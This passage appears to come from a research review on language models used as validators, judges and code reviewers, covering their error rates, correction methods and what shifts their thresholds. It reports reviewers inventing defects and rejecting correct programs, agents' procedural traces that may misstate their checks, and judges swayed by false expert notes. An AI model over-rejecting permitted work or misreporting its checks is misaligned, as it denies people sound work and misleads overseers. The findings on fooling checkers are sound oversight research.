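That last figure is less impressive than it sounds. Calibration uses five of the six labelled generators, so the "maximum" error is the error on the one remaining generator, averaged over the six possible choices. Five of the generators also had similar valid shares, between 92.8% and 95.4%. Guessing each generator's valid share from the average of the other five, without running a validator, would be off by 2.3 points on average. The regression does better, but nobody has shown that it would work as well on a generator much worse than the rest.

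### Correcting an acceptance rate

With a single validator whose error rates are known, the regression reduces to the correction from Lee and colleagues described earlier. If a is the share of valid items that the validator accepts and b is its false acceptance rate, then

true valid share = (share accepted − b) / (a − b).

Suppose a validator accepts 96% of valid items and 75% of invalid ones, and it accepts 90% of a new generator's output. The true valid share is then (0.90 − 0.75) / (0.96 − 0.75), or about 71%. If it accepts 88% instead, the share is 0.13 / 0.21, or about 62%. A two-point change in the acceptance rate therefore changes the result by more than nine points.

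The correction is fragile because the validator accepts valid and invalid items at similar rates. It would accept 75% of items if all were invalid and 96% if all were valid. Because these rates are only 21 points apart, the correction multiplies any error in the observed acceptance rate by almost five. An observed rate of 97% would imply that more than 100% of the items were valid.

Errors in a and b matter just as much. Suppose a developer estimates them from 100 valid and 100 invalid examples labeled by humans. Under the variance formula that Lee and colleagues use, the 95% interval around the 71% estimate would be roughly 35 points wide, even with unlimited output for the validator to judge. Using the same 200 labels to grade a random sample of the new generator's output would give an interval about 13 points wide. Lee and colleagues made a similar comparison on Chatbot Arena, where people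 vote for the better of two answers. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat direct human grading, though stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, James Fiedler had Mistral Large assess Gemma 3 12B's reasoning on law questions. Gemma answered 33% of the questions correctly, but Mistral Large approved 72% of its answers. The corrected estimate of Gemma's accuracy, 35%, was close to the truth, but its 95% interval ran from 0% to 65%, which makes the estimate nearly useless.

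Fiedler got better results from PPI++, which starts with the accuracy on the human-labelled examples and uses the judge only to refine it. The method gives less weight to the verdicts of a less informative judge. For the law questions, it gave an estimate of 37% with an interval from 29% to 45%. However, it needs human labels for each generator, whereas the simpler correction can reuse error rates measured on an older generator.

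The correction is attractive because error rates can be reused, but a validator's error rates may differ between generators. On biology questions, Mistral Large accepted 99% of the correct answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 75% of those from Gemma. Gemma's true score was about five points higher than Qwen's. When Fiedler corrected both scores with the error rates measured on Qwen's answers, Gemma appeared to be 33 points worse, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero.

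### Mistakes by stronger generators are harder to catch

False acceptance rates also vary predictably between generators. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check one another's solutions to 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and natural-language reasoning. The models were GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Each served as both a generator of solutions and a verifier, which checked solutions without seeing the correct answers.

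Verifiers accepted a larger share of wrong answers when the generator was stronger. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those by Qwen3-32B. Both Qwen models come from the same developer, which may explain part of this increase, but the trend held for nearly all the verifiers. Acceptance of correct solutions was high for most verifier-generator pairs and rose only slightly with the generator's strength.

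Strong models mostly fail on hard problems, which could have produced this pattern by itself. Zhou and colleagues therefore compared generators only on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once in 64 attempts. Errors in the answer key may still exaggerate the trend somewhat, because the selection would always keep problems with a wrong key. On those problems, a strong model's correct solution is marked wrong, and so is a verifier that accepts it.

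Zhou and colleagues' proposed explanation is that weak models make mistakes that are easy to see. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, was asked for the probability that two primes chosen at random from the first six have an even sum. It correctly noted that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, then counted that case as even and concluded that the probability was 100%. The verifier could reject this solution because it contradicted itself. A stronger model is more likely to overlook a case early on and then reason consistently to a wrong answer. To check this on a larger scale, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini search almost 99,000 wrong solutions for contradictions, basic arithmetic or factual errors, and missing final answers. The share with such faults fell steadily as the generators got stronger. This evidence also comes from a model acting as a checker, though looking for a contradiction is easier than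 judging a whole solution.

The trend persisted when the verifier was a larger model (Qwen3-235B), when two Qwen3 models reasoned at length before judging, and when the prompt told the verifier to solve the problem first. Replacing a small verifier with GPT-4o also helped little when the generator was strong.

This trend is bad for scalable oversight, because a checker that stays the same becomes more lenient as the model it supervises improves. The trend also undermines the correction above. Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of correct solutions from either an old or a new generator, but accepts 32% of wrong solutions from the old one and 83% from the new one. If the new generator is right half the time, the verifier will accept 89% of its solutions. Correcting this with the old error rates gives an estimated accuracy of a little over 90%, which is slightly further from the true 50% than the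 uncorrected 89%.

Verifiers rejected correct solutions more often on hard problems, often because they compared the solution with a wrong answer they had worked out themselves. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, reports a false rejection rate of 49% on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest. A verifier that approves nearly everything on routine work may therefore be much stricter on difficult work.

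### Recent models as validators of test questions

Newer models still miss most of the bad items on at least one task. Tang and Qu tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (November 2026). A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, one meant to be acceptable and the other not. Researchers use these pairs to test language models, and normally ask native speakers to confirm that the intended sentence is the better one.

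Tang and Qu used 348 English sentence pairs, each judged by about 20 people, and 1,693 pairs in Quebec French, each judged by 12. They counted a pair as bad if no more than half of the people chose the intended sentence, which was true of 19 English and 112 French pairs. In one test, the models chose the more natural sentence of each pair. In the other, they rated every sentence separately from 1 to 5, and a pair was flagged unless the intended sentence scored higher.

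When they chose between the English sentences, the models agreed with the majority of the human judges on 93.7% to 95.3% of the pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did (93.4%). Yet they caught only 9% to 20% of the bad pairs, whereas a single person caught 47%. High agreement is again a poor guide, because about 95% of the pairs are good. The approximate error rates are:

| Validator | False acceptance, English | False rejection, English | False acceptance, French | False rejection, French |
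|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 53% | 11% | 50% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, choosing | 91% | 0.6% | 59% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, choosing | 80% | 3% | 54% | 7% |
| GPT-6 Luna, choosing | 83% | 3% | 62% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, rating | 61% | 7% | 25% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, rating | 48% | 16% | 32% | 20% |
| GPT-6 Luna, rating | 62% | 17% | 32% | 26% |

Rating the sentences separately caught more bad pairs but also flagged many more good ones. In French, which has enough bad pairs to calculate d′ meaningfully, d′ is between 1.1 and 1.5 for every model under both methods, and about 1.2 for one person. So changing the method mostly moved the threshold for flagging a pair. The English figures are much less certain because there are only 19 bad pairs, and the difference between catching 9% and 47% of them is about seven pairs.

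This leniency differs from the kind found with student programs. When the models chose between two sentences, the prompt didn't reveal which one the benchmark's authors had intended, so the models can't simply have been agreeing with a label. When Tang and Qu showed them the label in a follow-up test and asked whether most native speakers would agree with it, the models caught more of the bad English pairs (28% to 40%). It seems more likely that the models share the authors' idea of correct grammar and miss where ordinary speakers depart from it. A "bad" pair may also reflect a dialect difference rather than a mistake by the authors.

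The good pairs that the models flagged were also harder for other language models. Tang and Qu gave the same pairs to ten small open models and counted how often each assigned a higher probability to the intended sentence. Among pairs that people supported, accuracy was 18.9 points lower on those flagged by Gemini's ratings than on the rest. Removing all the flagged pairs raised the ten models' average score by 5.6 points, while removing the same number at random made no difference. Cleaning a benchmark this way makes it easier for language models, because the validator discards questions that people find clear but models get wrong. A repeat of the experiment in Dutch, with the methods fixed in advance, found an accuracy gap of 13.4 points.

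Recent models can also err strongly toward rejection. In *VerifierBench* (2026), 19 models, including GPT-6 Astra, wrote programs to check whether AI agents had completed their tasks. Depending on the model, these programs rejected between 30% and 79% of the valid solutions and accepted between 4% and 21% of the invalid ones.

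## Code reviewers that reject correct programs

Jain and colleagues' validators passed most of the bad comments on student programs. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found the opposite bias, toward rejection, when models judged programs rather than comments. They gave five models a written requirement and a short Python function, and asked whether the function met the requirement, without letting the models run the code.

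The functions came from HumanEval, MBPP and the much smaller QuixBugs, which are all public sets of exercises. Each of the roughly 700 tasks had a reference solution, which counted as correct, and a version with a known bug. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 3.1 24B, all well behind the best models of late 2026.

### Asking for an explanation and a fix

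Jin and Chen used three prompts. The shortest asked only for "yes" or "no", and another also asked for a brief explanation. The full prompt asked for a yes or no and, if the answer was no, an explanation and a corrected program. Each cell below gives the false rejection rate, then the false acceptance rate.

| Benchmark and model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
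| HumanEval, GPT-4o | 26% / 2% | 59% / 0% | 73% / 0% |
| HumanEval, Gemini | 26% / 9% | 23% / 7% | 34% / 5% |
| HumanEval, Claude | 26% / 2% | 34% / 1% | 36% / 1% |
| HumanEval, Llama | 57% / 17% | 87% / 7% | 84% / 6% |
| HumanEval, Mistral | 36% / 7% | 31% / 15% | 49% / 5% |
| MBPP, GPT-4o | 36% / 4% | 74% / 0% | 88% / near 0% |
| MBPP, Gemini | 35% / 10% | 35% / 11% | 40% / 8% |
| MBPP, Claude | 59% / 7% | 56% / 7% | 62% / 5% |
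| MBPP, Llama | 75% / 4% | 92% / 0.4% | 88% / 2% |
| MBPP, Mistral | 61% / 5% | 48% / 7% | 74% / 4% |

GPT-4o changed the most. On MBPP, it rejected 267 more correct programs with the full prompt than with the verdict-only prompt, and caught at most 19 more buggy ones. On HumanEval, asking for an explanation moved its criterion from about −0.6 to −1.5 but hardly changed its d′ (2.6 to 2.5). It already caught every buggy program when asked for an explanation, so the extra rejections when it was also asked for a fix were all of correct programs.

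The other models are less consistent. Mistral became more lenient when it had to explain its verdicts, and Gemini's results barely changed. Some of the smaller differences may be noise. When Jin and Chen used the full prompt again as the baseline for their remedy, Gemini rejected 25% of the correct HumanEval programs instead of 34%, and Claude rejected 46% instead of 36%. QuixBugs has only 40 pairs, but under the full prompt Llama rejected more of the correct programs (78%) than of the buggy ones (70%).

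The full prompt doesn't test whether reasoning makes reviewers worse, because it asks for the yes or no before the explanation. A model writes its answer from left to right, so the explanation comes too late to affect the verdict. The request itself must have caused the change, perhaps because a prompt that provides for a fix implies that something is broken. Jin and Chen acknowledge that a prompt can signal different review criteria.

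An earlier paper, *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (Jin and Chen, 2025), supports the same conclusion. It tested two prompts that asked for the analysis before the verdict and didn't ask for a fix. The first told the model to list the conditions in the requirement and check each one. The second told it to describe what the program should do and what it does, then compare the two. Across three models and the same three benchmarks, the false rejection rate was lower than with the verdict-only prompt in 14 of 18 comparisons. GPT-4o's rate on HumanEval fell from 48% to 28% with the first prompt and to 15% with the second. However, the experiment used only correct programs, so the new prompts may simply have made the models more likely to accept any program.

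### The reasons reviewers give

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct programs by their main complaint. The most common complaint (48%) was that the logic was wrong or a step was missing, often with no example of an input on which the program would fail. Other explanations relied on a requirement that nobody had stated (14%), a supposed boundary mistake such as "<" where "≤" belonged (13%), or a misreading of the requirement (12%). The rest included speculation about crashes, worries about extreme inputs, and complaints about speed or style.

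Jin and Chen had GPT-4o check whether the models' explanations contradicted their verdicts. It found 61 contradictions in its own responses, and in 93% of them it had rejected a program that its explanation described as correct. When Gemini contradicted itself, it had usually accepted a program and then described a fault in it. Even when a model rightly rejected a buggy program, its explanation named the right kind of bug only 38% to 75% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark, so a programmer who trusts the explanation may fix the wrong thing.

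Models invent objections to correct definitions as well as to correct code. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 was the only model tested that accepted most of the correct definitions, and it often accepted falsified ones too.

Newer reviewers that can run code seem to invent fewer defects. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 review 90 changes to Django, a Python web framework, at three levels of effort. Depending on the model and the effort, they rejected 6% to 20% of the 35 correct changes. Of the 27 false rejections, 18 pointed to a real defect that the project's official fix shares, and only one described a defect that doesn't occur. Two of the tested models, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, classified the rejections, and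 no person checked their classifications.

A reviewer can therefore be right about a defect and still have its verdict counted as a false rejection. Jin and Chen similarly warn that the benchmark tests in their own data may be incomplete, and that a "correct" solution may reflect only one of several reasonable readings of the requirement, so some of the false rejections they report may be defensible. But these problems can't explain the differences between prompts, because the programs were the same each time.

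### Letting the proposed fix decide

Jin and Chen's remedy is a fix-guided verification filter. When a reviewer rejects a program and supplies a fix, the filter runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the requirement.

| Original program | Proposed fix | Final verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes, with the same outputs | Accept, since the fix changed nothing |
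| Passes | Fails | Accept, since the fix broke working code |
| Fails | Passes | Reject |
| Fails | Fails | Use the benchmark's tests alone and let the reviewer judge again, up to twice; if that settles nothing, reject |

The filter removed more than half of the false rejections, at a small cost in false acceptances. These are averages over the five models under the full prompt:

| Benchmark | False rejection before | After | False acceptance before | After |
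|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 54.8% | 16.3% | 3.7% | 4.6% |
| MBPP | 69.0% | 28.9% | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| QuixBugs | 51.0% | 24.0% | 14.5% | 16.5% |

These gains depend heavily on having the benchmark's tests. Reference solutions are expected to pass them, so anyone who has the tests could run them and skip the reviewer. The study set out to examine reviewers that have only a requirement and some code. In that situation, the filter would have to rely on generated tests, which can also be too strict. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), test suites written by models caught 94% to 99.8% of wrong solutions but passed only 19% to 42% of correct ones. Suites that accepted a known correct solution rejected at most 5% of the other correct solutions, but a reviewer of new code has no such solution for screening the tests.

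The filter also works only on code that can run in isolation, which rules out many changes to large systems with hidden dependencies. It can't check complaints about security or maintainability that the tests don't cover, and it doesn't recheck programs the reviewer has accepted. *CIVER* (Song, 2026) develops a related idea for code review, using repair-like changes to separate real defects from unsupported findings.

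### Twenty-one evaluators in production

False rejections cause the most trouble when real failures are rare. MagicSchool, a company whose AI tools serve millions of teachers, uses language models to look for faults in its products' responses, such as factual errors, excessive praise or mishandled cries for help. Each evaluator looks for one kind of failure, and its flags go to a queue for human analysts after the response has been sent. Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026) report in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* that false flags came to dominate that queue. Over six months, 2.5 million evaluations produced 140,000 flags, and a second model failed to confirm 94% of them. An upgrade to the judge model once cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, though the products hadn't got worse.

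Rohlfs and colleagues remark that false rejections far outnumber real failures even at a false rejection rate of 1%. At MagicSchool's volume, that rate would produce about 25,000 false flags, roughly three times the number of flags that the second model confirmed.

The team made three changes to 21 evaluators:

- **Repeated runs.** Most evaluators now run the same judge several times, up to five, and raise a flag only if every run fails the response. The process stops at the first pass, so it usually costs little more than a single run. Split verdicts go into a lower-priority record.
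- **A judge for each job.** The team chose between Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 for each evaluator separately.
- **Softer instructions.** Many evaluators now flag only failures that are unambiguous, that dominate the response, or that show in the response as a whole. The sycophancy evaluator used to flag any response with three phrases of excessive praise close together. It now needs at least five, and the praise must visibly crowd out the teaching.

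To keep severe failures detectable, the team built 570 artificial examples of them, between 12 and 79 per evaluator. People reviewed every example and discarded the borderline ones. An evaluator in the most critical group, which includes student safety, had to catch all of its examples before the team would deploy it. The team threw out one draft of the safety instructions because it allowed a response that helped with a student's homework question but ignored the distress in the same message. Along with the softer wording, nine evaluators also got stricter wording for priority failures.

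On 2,482 artificial test conversations, flags fell from 4,002 to 88, while confirmed failures among them rose from 24 to 43. With 21 verdicts per conversation, the false rejection rate fell from about 7.6% to 0.09%. All 21 evaluators caught every severe example, whereas eight had missed some before.

Those results come from the same conversations the team used to choose the settings, so they probably overstate how well the new system works. The severe examples are also deliberately obvious, and nobody measured how many moderate failures the new system misses. Rohlfs and colleagues say the unanimity rule would be wrong for a system that has to block harmful messages as they appear. They also did not test the three changes separately, though tripling the runs alone cut flags by about 40% on three evaluators. Their records suggest that the rewritten instructions mattered most.

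### Why the validators lean the other way

Jain and colleagues used GPT-4o as a validator, and Jin and Chen used it as a reviewer, so differences between models can't fully explain the opposite results.

The two biases might share a cause, though nobody has tested this. Every student program in Jain and colleagues' test was faulty, so accepting a comment usually meant agreeing that the code had a fault. In Jin and Chen's test, rejecting a program meant the same thing. A model biased towards finding faults in code would therefore be too lenient with feedback and too strict with programs.

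The prompts also differed. Jain and colleagues showed the validator the test results and a corrected program, and had it analyse each comment before labelling it. They told it that the comments came from a teaching assistant but might be invalid, and their worked example included a comment labelled "valid". In their full prompt, Jin and Chen cast the model as a senior engineer and required the verdict first, with extra work only after a "no".

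Changing only the wording of a prompt can switch a model from rejecting most programs to accepting most of them. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B accepted only 10% of correct programs and no wrong ones under a strict prompt, but 97% of correct and 92% of wrong ones under a balanced prompt. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) found a smaller effect when models looked for security flaws. Asking them to identify violations raised the share of vulnerable code they caught by 16 percentage points over neutral wording, while asking them to verify compliance lowered it by 3.5 points.

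The kind of mistake probably also matters. Jin and Chen's bugs were in short exercises, where a wrong operator or value is fairly easy to spot. On harder material, code reviewers can lean towards acceptance too. In *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026), 14 models checking formal properties of programs missed 1,069 violations and raised 148 false alarms. Shen and colleagues chose wrong changes that had passed the benchmark's ordinary tests, and their reviewers accepted 45% to 78% of them.

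Shen and colleagues' instructions contributed to that leniency, since they allowed a rejection only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered. In 111 of the 290 false acceptances, the reviewer described the defect and passed the change anyway. Some of those decisions may have been right. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checks. (Shen develops the review tool that prompted the study.)

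Raising Opus 5.5's effort from low to high cut its false acceptance rate from 67% to 45%, while its false rejection rate stayed at 6%. Jin and Chen's longer prompts didn't help GPT-4o in this way. With more effort, Opus 5.5 did more reasoning and more checks with tools before giving its verdict, so the extra work could affect the decision.

No study has yet used the same models and programs to test three factors separately: whether the verdict comes before or after the analysis, how the worked example is labelled, and who is said to have written the feedback. Having the same models judge both programs and comments about them would also show whether a single expectation of faults produces both biases.

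## How surrounding text moves a checker's threshold

Jin and Chen changed what they asked their reviewers to do. Two other experiments from 2026 kept the request and the claim the same and changed only the text around them. In one, a longer account of the worker model's checks led several checkers to reject more correct work. In the other, checkers rejected work less often after they had audited and repaired something else. Both changes moved the threshold without clearly changing how well the checkers told wrong claims from correct ones.

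### Accounts of the worker's checks

AI agents often deliver an answer with a description of how they reached it, including the sources they consulted and the checks they made. Chen and colleagues call this description a procedural trace. It may not match what the model did. A confident trace could persuade a checker that nothing is left to verify, or give the checker more statements to doubt.

In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, MiniMax M2.5, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-Next 80B audited restaurant recommendations built from Yelp reviews. The models were told that the assistant was sometimes wrong and that they should verify its claims against the evidence.

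One of the 19 tasks asks for the best French restaurant in Nashville, with requirements for budget, food and service. The checker sees four candidates with their price tiers, seven review excerpts and a recommendation. Le Sel, in price tier 2 of 4, meets all three requirements. Chateau West, in tier 3, fails on budget, and one reviewer complains about an $80 meal for two. The assistant recommends Le Sel in the correct version of the task and Chateau West in the wrong one. The recommendation comes with one of four levels of trace:

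- **None:** the recommendation alone.
- **Concise:** four steps, from reading the user's criteria to choosing the best match.
- **Detailed:** seven steps, including a check of each criterion that ends by declaring it satisfied.
- **Flawed verification:** the detailed trace plus a claim to have re-examined the budget evidence and confirmed it, which is false for Chateau West.

Chen and colleagues also varied the labels on the evidence. They labeled every excerpt with its topic and sentiment, such as "price, negative", but named the restaurant in only half of the trials. Without the name, a checker can't match any of the seven Nashville excerpts to a candidate. A company dashboard can create the same problem if it collects every complaint about price but drops the name of the business.

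Each model judged every combination three times, which gave 4,551 usable verdicts. These are the pooled results without labels:

| Trace | False acceptance | False rejection | d′ | c | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4% | 39% | 2.4 | −0.9 | 80% |
| Concise | 1% | 50% | 2.3 | −1.1 | 75% |
| Detailed | 0% | 60% | 2.7 | −1.6 | 70% |
| Flawed verification | 0% | 60% | 2.7 | −1.6 | 70% |

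Across the labeled and unlabeled conditions combined, the checkers caught 99% to 100% of the wrong recommendations at every level of trace, and in 98% of those cases they named the requirement that the restaurant failed. But longer traces made the checkers reject far more correct recommendations.

The d′ values are less precise than they look because there were almost no misses. Each row includes only about 285 verdicts on wrong recommendations. With the usual correction for rates of 100%, a single miss would have lowered d′ for the detailed trace from 2.7 to 2.3. The data rule out a collapse in sensitivity, but not a modest change.

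The increase in false rejections came mostly from three models:

| Model | No labels: no trace → flawed verification | Labels: no trace → flawed verification |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 58% → 96% | 25% → 65% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% → 75% | 26% → 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% → 58% | 5% → 30% |
| The two Claude models | 22% → 30% and 26% → 37% | Nearly flat |

Chance could explain the small rises for the Claude models, given 19 tasks. Both models come from Anthropic, so the experiment can't separate the effect of size from the effect of Anthropic's training.

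Chen and colleagues argue that the models reacted to the claims of verification rather than to length, since the longest trace was no worse than the detailed one. Qwen3-Next 80B rejected slightly fewer correct recommendations with the longest trace (96%) than with the detailed one (98%). However, a length effect that levels off would produce the same result, and the experiment had no neutral text of equal length to rule that out.

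### What the labels fixed

Labelling the excerpts cut the odds of a false rejection by about two thirds, but false rejections still rose with the trace. Qwen3-Next 80B's false rejection rate rose by 40 points with labels and 38 without, and Gemma's rose by 25 points with labels and 21 without.

Two language models, one of them also among the five checkers, sorted the stated reasons for all 934 false rejections, and people confirmed a sample. Without labels, the stated reason in about 60% of the false rejections was that the checker could not tell which restaurant a review described. This is a fair objection from a checker instructed to verify everything. With labels, no objections of this kind were found.

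Labels eliminated the complaint, but probably not all of the rejections attributed to it. Without labels, this was the stated reason for about 355 of the 592 false rejections, yet adding labels reduced the total by only 250. Rejections on the grounds that no review positively confirmed a requirement rose from about 60 to about 170. A checker already inclined to reject may give a different reason when the first no longer applies. If so, its stated reasons are a poor guide to what would change its verdict.

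Qwen3-Next 80B, the worst checker, was almost as confident when it wrongly rejected a recommendation (an average of 94.4 out of 100) as when it rightly accepted one (94.9). Gemma's averages were 75.6 and 91.3, and those of Opus 4.6 were 66.1 and 79.8. Sending low-confidence verdicts to a person might therefore catch some of Gemma's false rejections, but almost none of Qwen's.

### What a stricter threshold costs

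Chen and colleagues calculate how the detailed trace would affect the checking of 1,000 recommendations, half of them wrong. Without a trace, the checkers would miss 7 errors and reject 195 correct recommendations. With the detailed trace, they would miss no errors and reject 300 correct recommendations. The trace prevents 7 misses but adds 105 false rejections, so it is worth using only if a missed error is more than 15 times as harmful as a false rejection.

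For any base rate b, a stricter threshold pays when

cost of a miss / cost of a false rejection > (rise in false rejection rate / fall in false acceptance rate) × (1 − b) / b.

Here the first factor is 21 / 1.4, or 15, and the second is 1. If only 5% of the recommendations were wrong, the second factor would be 19, and a missed error would have to be 285 times as bad as a false rejection. The 15 is rough because the 1.4% comes from about four misses. Three misses would have given 20, and six would have given 10.

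### Why other explanations make checkers lenient

The main limit of this experiment is that the evidence against a wrong choice was always visible, so it didn't test errors that take work to find. In the Nashville task, the price tier alone was enough to show that the choice was wrong.

Cai and colleagues found the opposite shift when they attached plausible explanations to answers about images. Here too, the judges could always see the images, but they found them much harder to read and passed 58% of the wrong answers even without an explanation. With an explanation attached, they also passed 36% to 39% of the wrong answers they had previously called "definitely incorrect".

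An explanation had to fit the answer to move the threshold towards acceptance. Generic text with no relevant content moved it slightly towards rejection, and an explanation taken from another question raised the false rejection rate by 31 percentage points. This may account for part of the difference between the two experiments, because Cai and colleagues' explanations gave reasons to believe the answer, whereas the restaurant traces mostly contained assertions that someone had checked it.

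The same text can also push different checkers in opposite directions. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, had judges assess Qwen3-8B's answers to 500 factual questions, with and without the reasoning that led to them. Only 23% of the answers were right. Tu and colleagues give each kind of mistake as a share of all answers, which converts as follows (answer alone → answer with reasoning):

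| Judge | False acceptance | False rejection | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 16% → 4% | 1.0 → 0.6 | +0.5 → +1.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 9% → 25% | 1.5 → 1.4 | +0.6 → 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% | 1.9 → 1.6 | +0.4 → −0.6 |

Sonnet's accuracy rose from 76% to 84%, and Tu and colleagues conclude from this that strong judges can use the reasoning as evidence. But most of the answers were wrong, so almost any move towards rejection would have raised accuracy. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers and the same error rates, Sonnet's accuracy would have fallen from 81% to 74%, and DeepSeek's would have risen from 73% to 76%.

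All the judges also became more accepting when the reasoning came from DeepSeek-V3.1, whose mistakes probably read more convincingly. Incoherent text made judges less accepting. When Tu and colleagues added four true but irrelevant statements to the start of Qwen3-8B's reasoning, the share of answers that GPT-4o accepted fell from 49% to 18%.

### A note from an expert

A false claim of expert review can also override evidence that a checker has already found. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) studied four judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files before deciding whether an agent had completed its task. They added a false note saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. Depending on the judge and dataset, the note reversed up to 40% of the verdicts that had been correct without it. In one case, the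 judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved to the new system but still failed the agent.

The note affected Claude Opus 4.7, one of the four judges, although the restaurant traces had barely changed its verdicts. This may be because a trace comes from the model under audit, which the checker has been told to distrust, while the note seemed to come from an independent expert. In 67% to 75% of the harmful reversals by the two Claude judges, the judge had reached the right conclusion itself and then deferred to the note. Some verdicts would have changed on a second run even without the note, but random variation wouldn't produce that pattern.

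On four of the five datasets, notes claiming failure caused more wrong verdicts than notes claiming success, so the usual error was a false rejection. Firm wording had more effect than tentative wording, and asserting that something was wrong had more effect than asking the judge to check for it. Even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work reversed about one in ten correct verdicts. Brown and colleagues also found more reversals when the Claude judges had investigated for longer, though this may be because difficult cases take longer and their verdicts are easier to reverse.

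A checker can see an earlier score without anyone planning it. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) points out that the score may stay in the context as a tag on a revised answer or as a label from a previous stage. In *Context Over Content* (2026), three judges became more lenient towards identical responses when the prompt mentioned the consequences of their verdicts. In cases where they became more lenient towards harmful responses, they flagged about 17% fewer of them on average.

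### A completed audit and repair

The second experiment is about pipelines in which one model finds faults and the same model, or another, repairs them. Mazaheri and Mazaheri tested whether doing this once changes how a model judges the next item. They had three open models audit a worked mathematics solution and then produce a corrected version. With that exchange still in the context, each model audited a different solution. The new request matched, character for character, the one the model received in a fresh conversation.

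Any earlier exchange might change the verdicts, so the researchers built a control in which the model had restated a mathematics problem in its own words instead of auditing a solution. The restatement's word count was chosen to match the audit's, and nothing in the exchange referred to errors or repairs. The control hardly changed the false rejection rate of two models and raised that of Qwen3.6-27B by 1.6 points.

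Compared with the filler, the audit and repair lowered false rejections for every model and every one of five wordings of the request:

| Model | False rejection, fresh conversation | Change from filler, first wording | Change across the five wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 18.5% | −4.0 points | −2.8 to −4.0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 23.2% | −3.6 points | −3.6 to −6.4 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 69.1% | −8.8 points | −6.3 to −11.5 |

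The criterion (c) moved towards acceptance in all 15 combinations, and the shift was statistically significant in 13. No combination showed a significant gain in d′, but a small gain is still possible, because the test was only half as sensitive to d′ as to c, and 13 of the 15 estimates of the change in d′ were positive.

The past repair affected Qwen3.6-35B-A3B more than an explicit instruction did. Telling the model that errors were very rare and that reviewers were criticised for false alarms lowered its false rejections by only 1.8 points, which may have been chance.

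The prospect of a later repair can have the opposite effect. Qwen3.6-27B's false rejection rate was about three points higher when it would have to repair the solution only if it reported an error than when it would have to repair it either way. Work avoidance would have led it to report fewer errors in the first case. The result is closer to what Jin and Chen found when they asked for a verdict and a fix in the same reply.

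The direction of the effect varies between models. Mazaheri and Mazaheri excluded two Gemma 4 models at the start because they didn't respond to any of three test instructions, including one to be strict and one to be lenient. For the larger of the two, the audit and repair raised false rejections by 1.6 points. The study didn't test any closed models.

### Why fewer flags helped

Reducing false rejections can be useful even without a gain in sensitivity if the checker was too strict to begin with. Calculated from the published rates, the three models' starting values of c were about −0.2, −0.3 and −1.2. If both kinds of error are equally bad and half the solutions are correct, the best threshold is c = 0, so moving towards acceptance brought all three models closer to it.

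With the first wording, the audit and repair lowered false rejections in the three models by 2.8, 3.5 and 6.5 points compared with a fresh conversation, but raised false acceptances by 0.3, 1.6 and 1.2 points. By the rule above, the change is worthwhile when correct and incorrect claims are equally common, unless a false acceptance is more than about nine, two or five times as harmful as a false rejection, in the same model order.

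One of the researchers read 50 of Ministral's false rejections from the fresh conversations and judged 41 (82%) wrong. Another eight were defensible on a strict reading, and one identified a probable error in the dataset's label. In one case, Ministral confirmed that five trees bearing six lemons a year would produce 300 lemons in ten years, but flagged the step for how it handled the units. By contrast, when Shen and colleagues tested Claude reviewers on code, most false rejections described a real defect.

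The 50 cases predate the change, so they don't directly show which flags disappeared. But 97% of the reduction was in flags for arithmetic or algebra, and none of the 21 sampled flags of those types was defensible. The main weakness is that one person made all these judgements, and they cover only one model.

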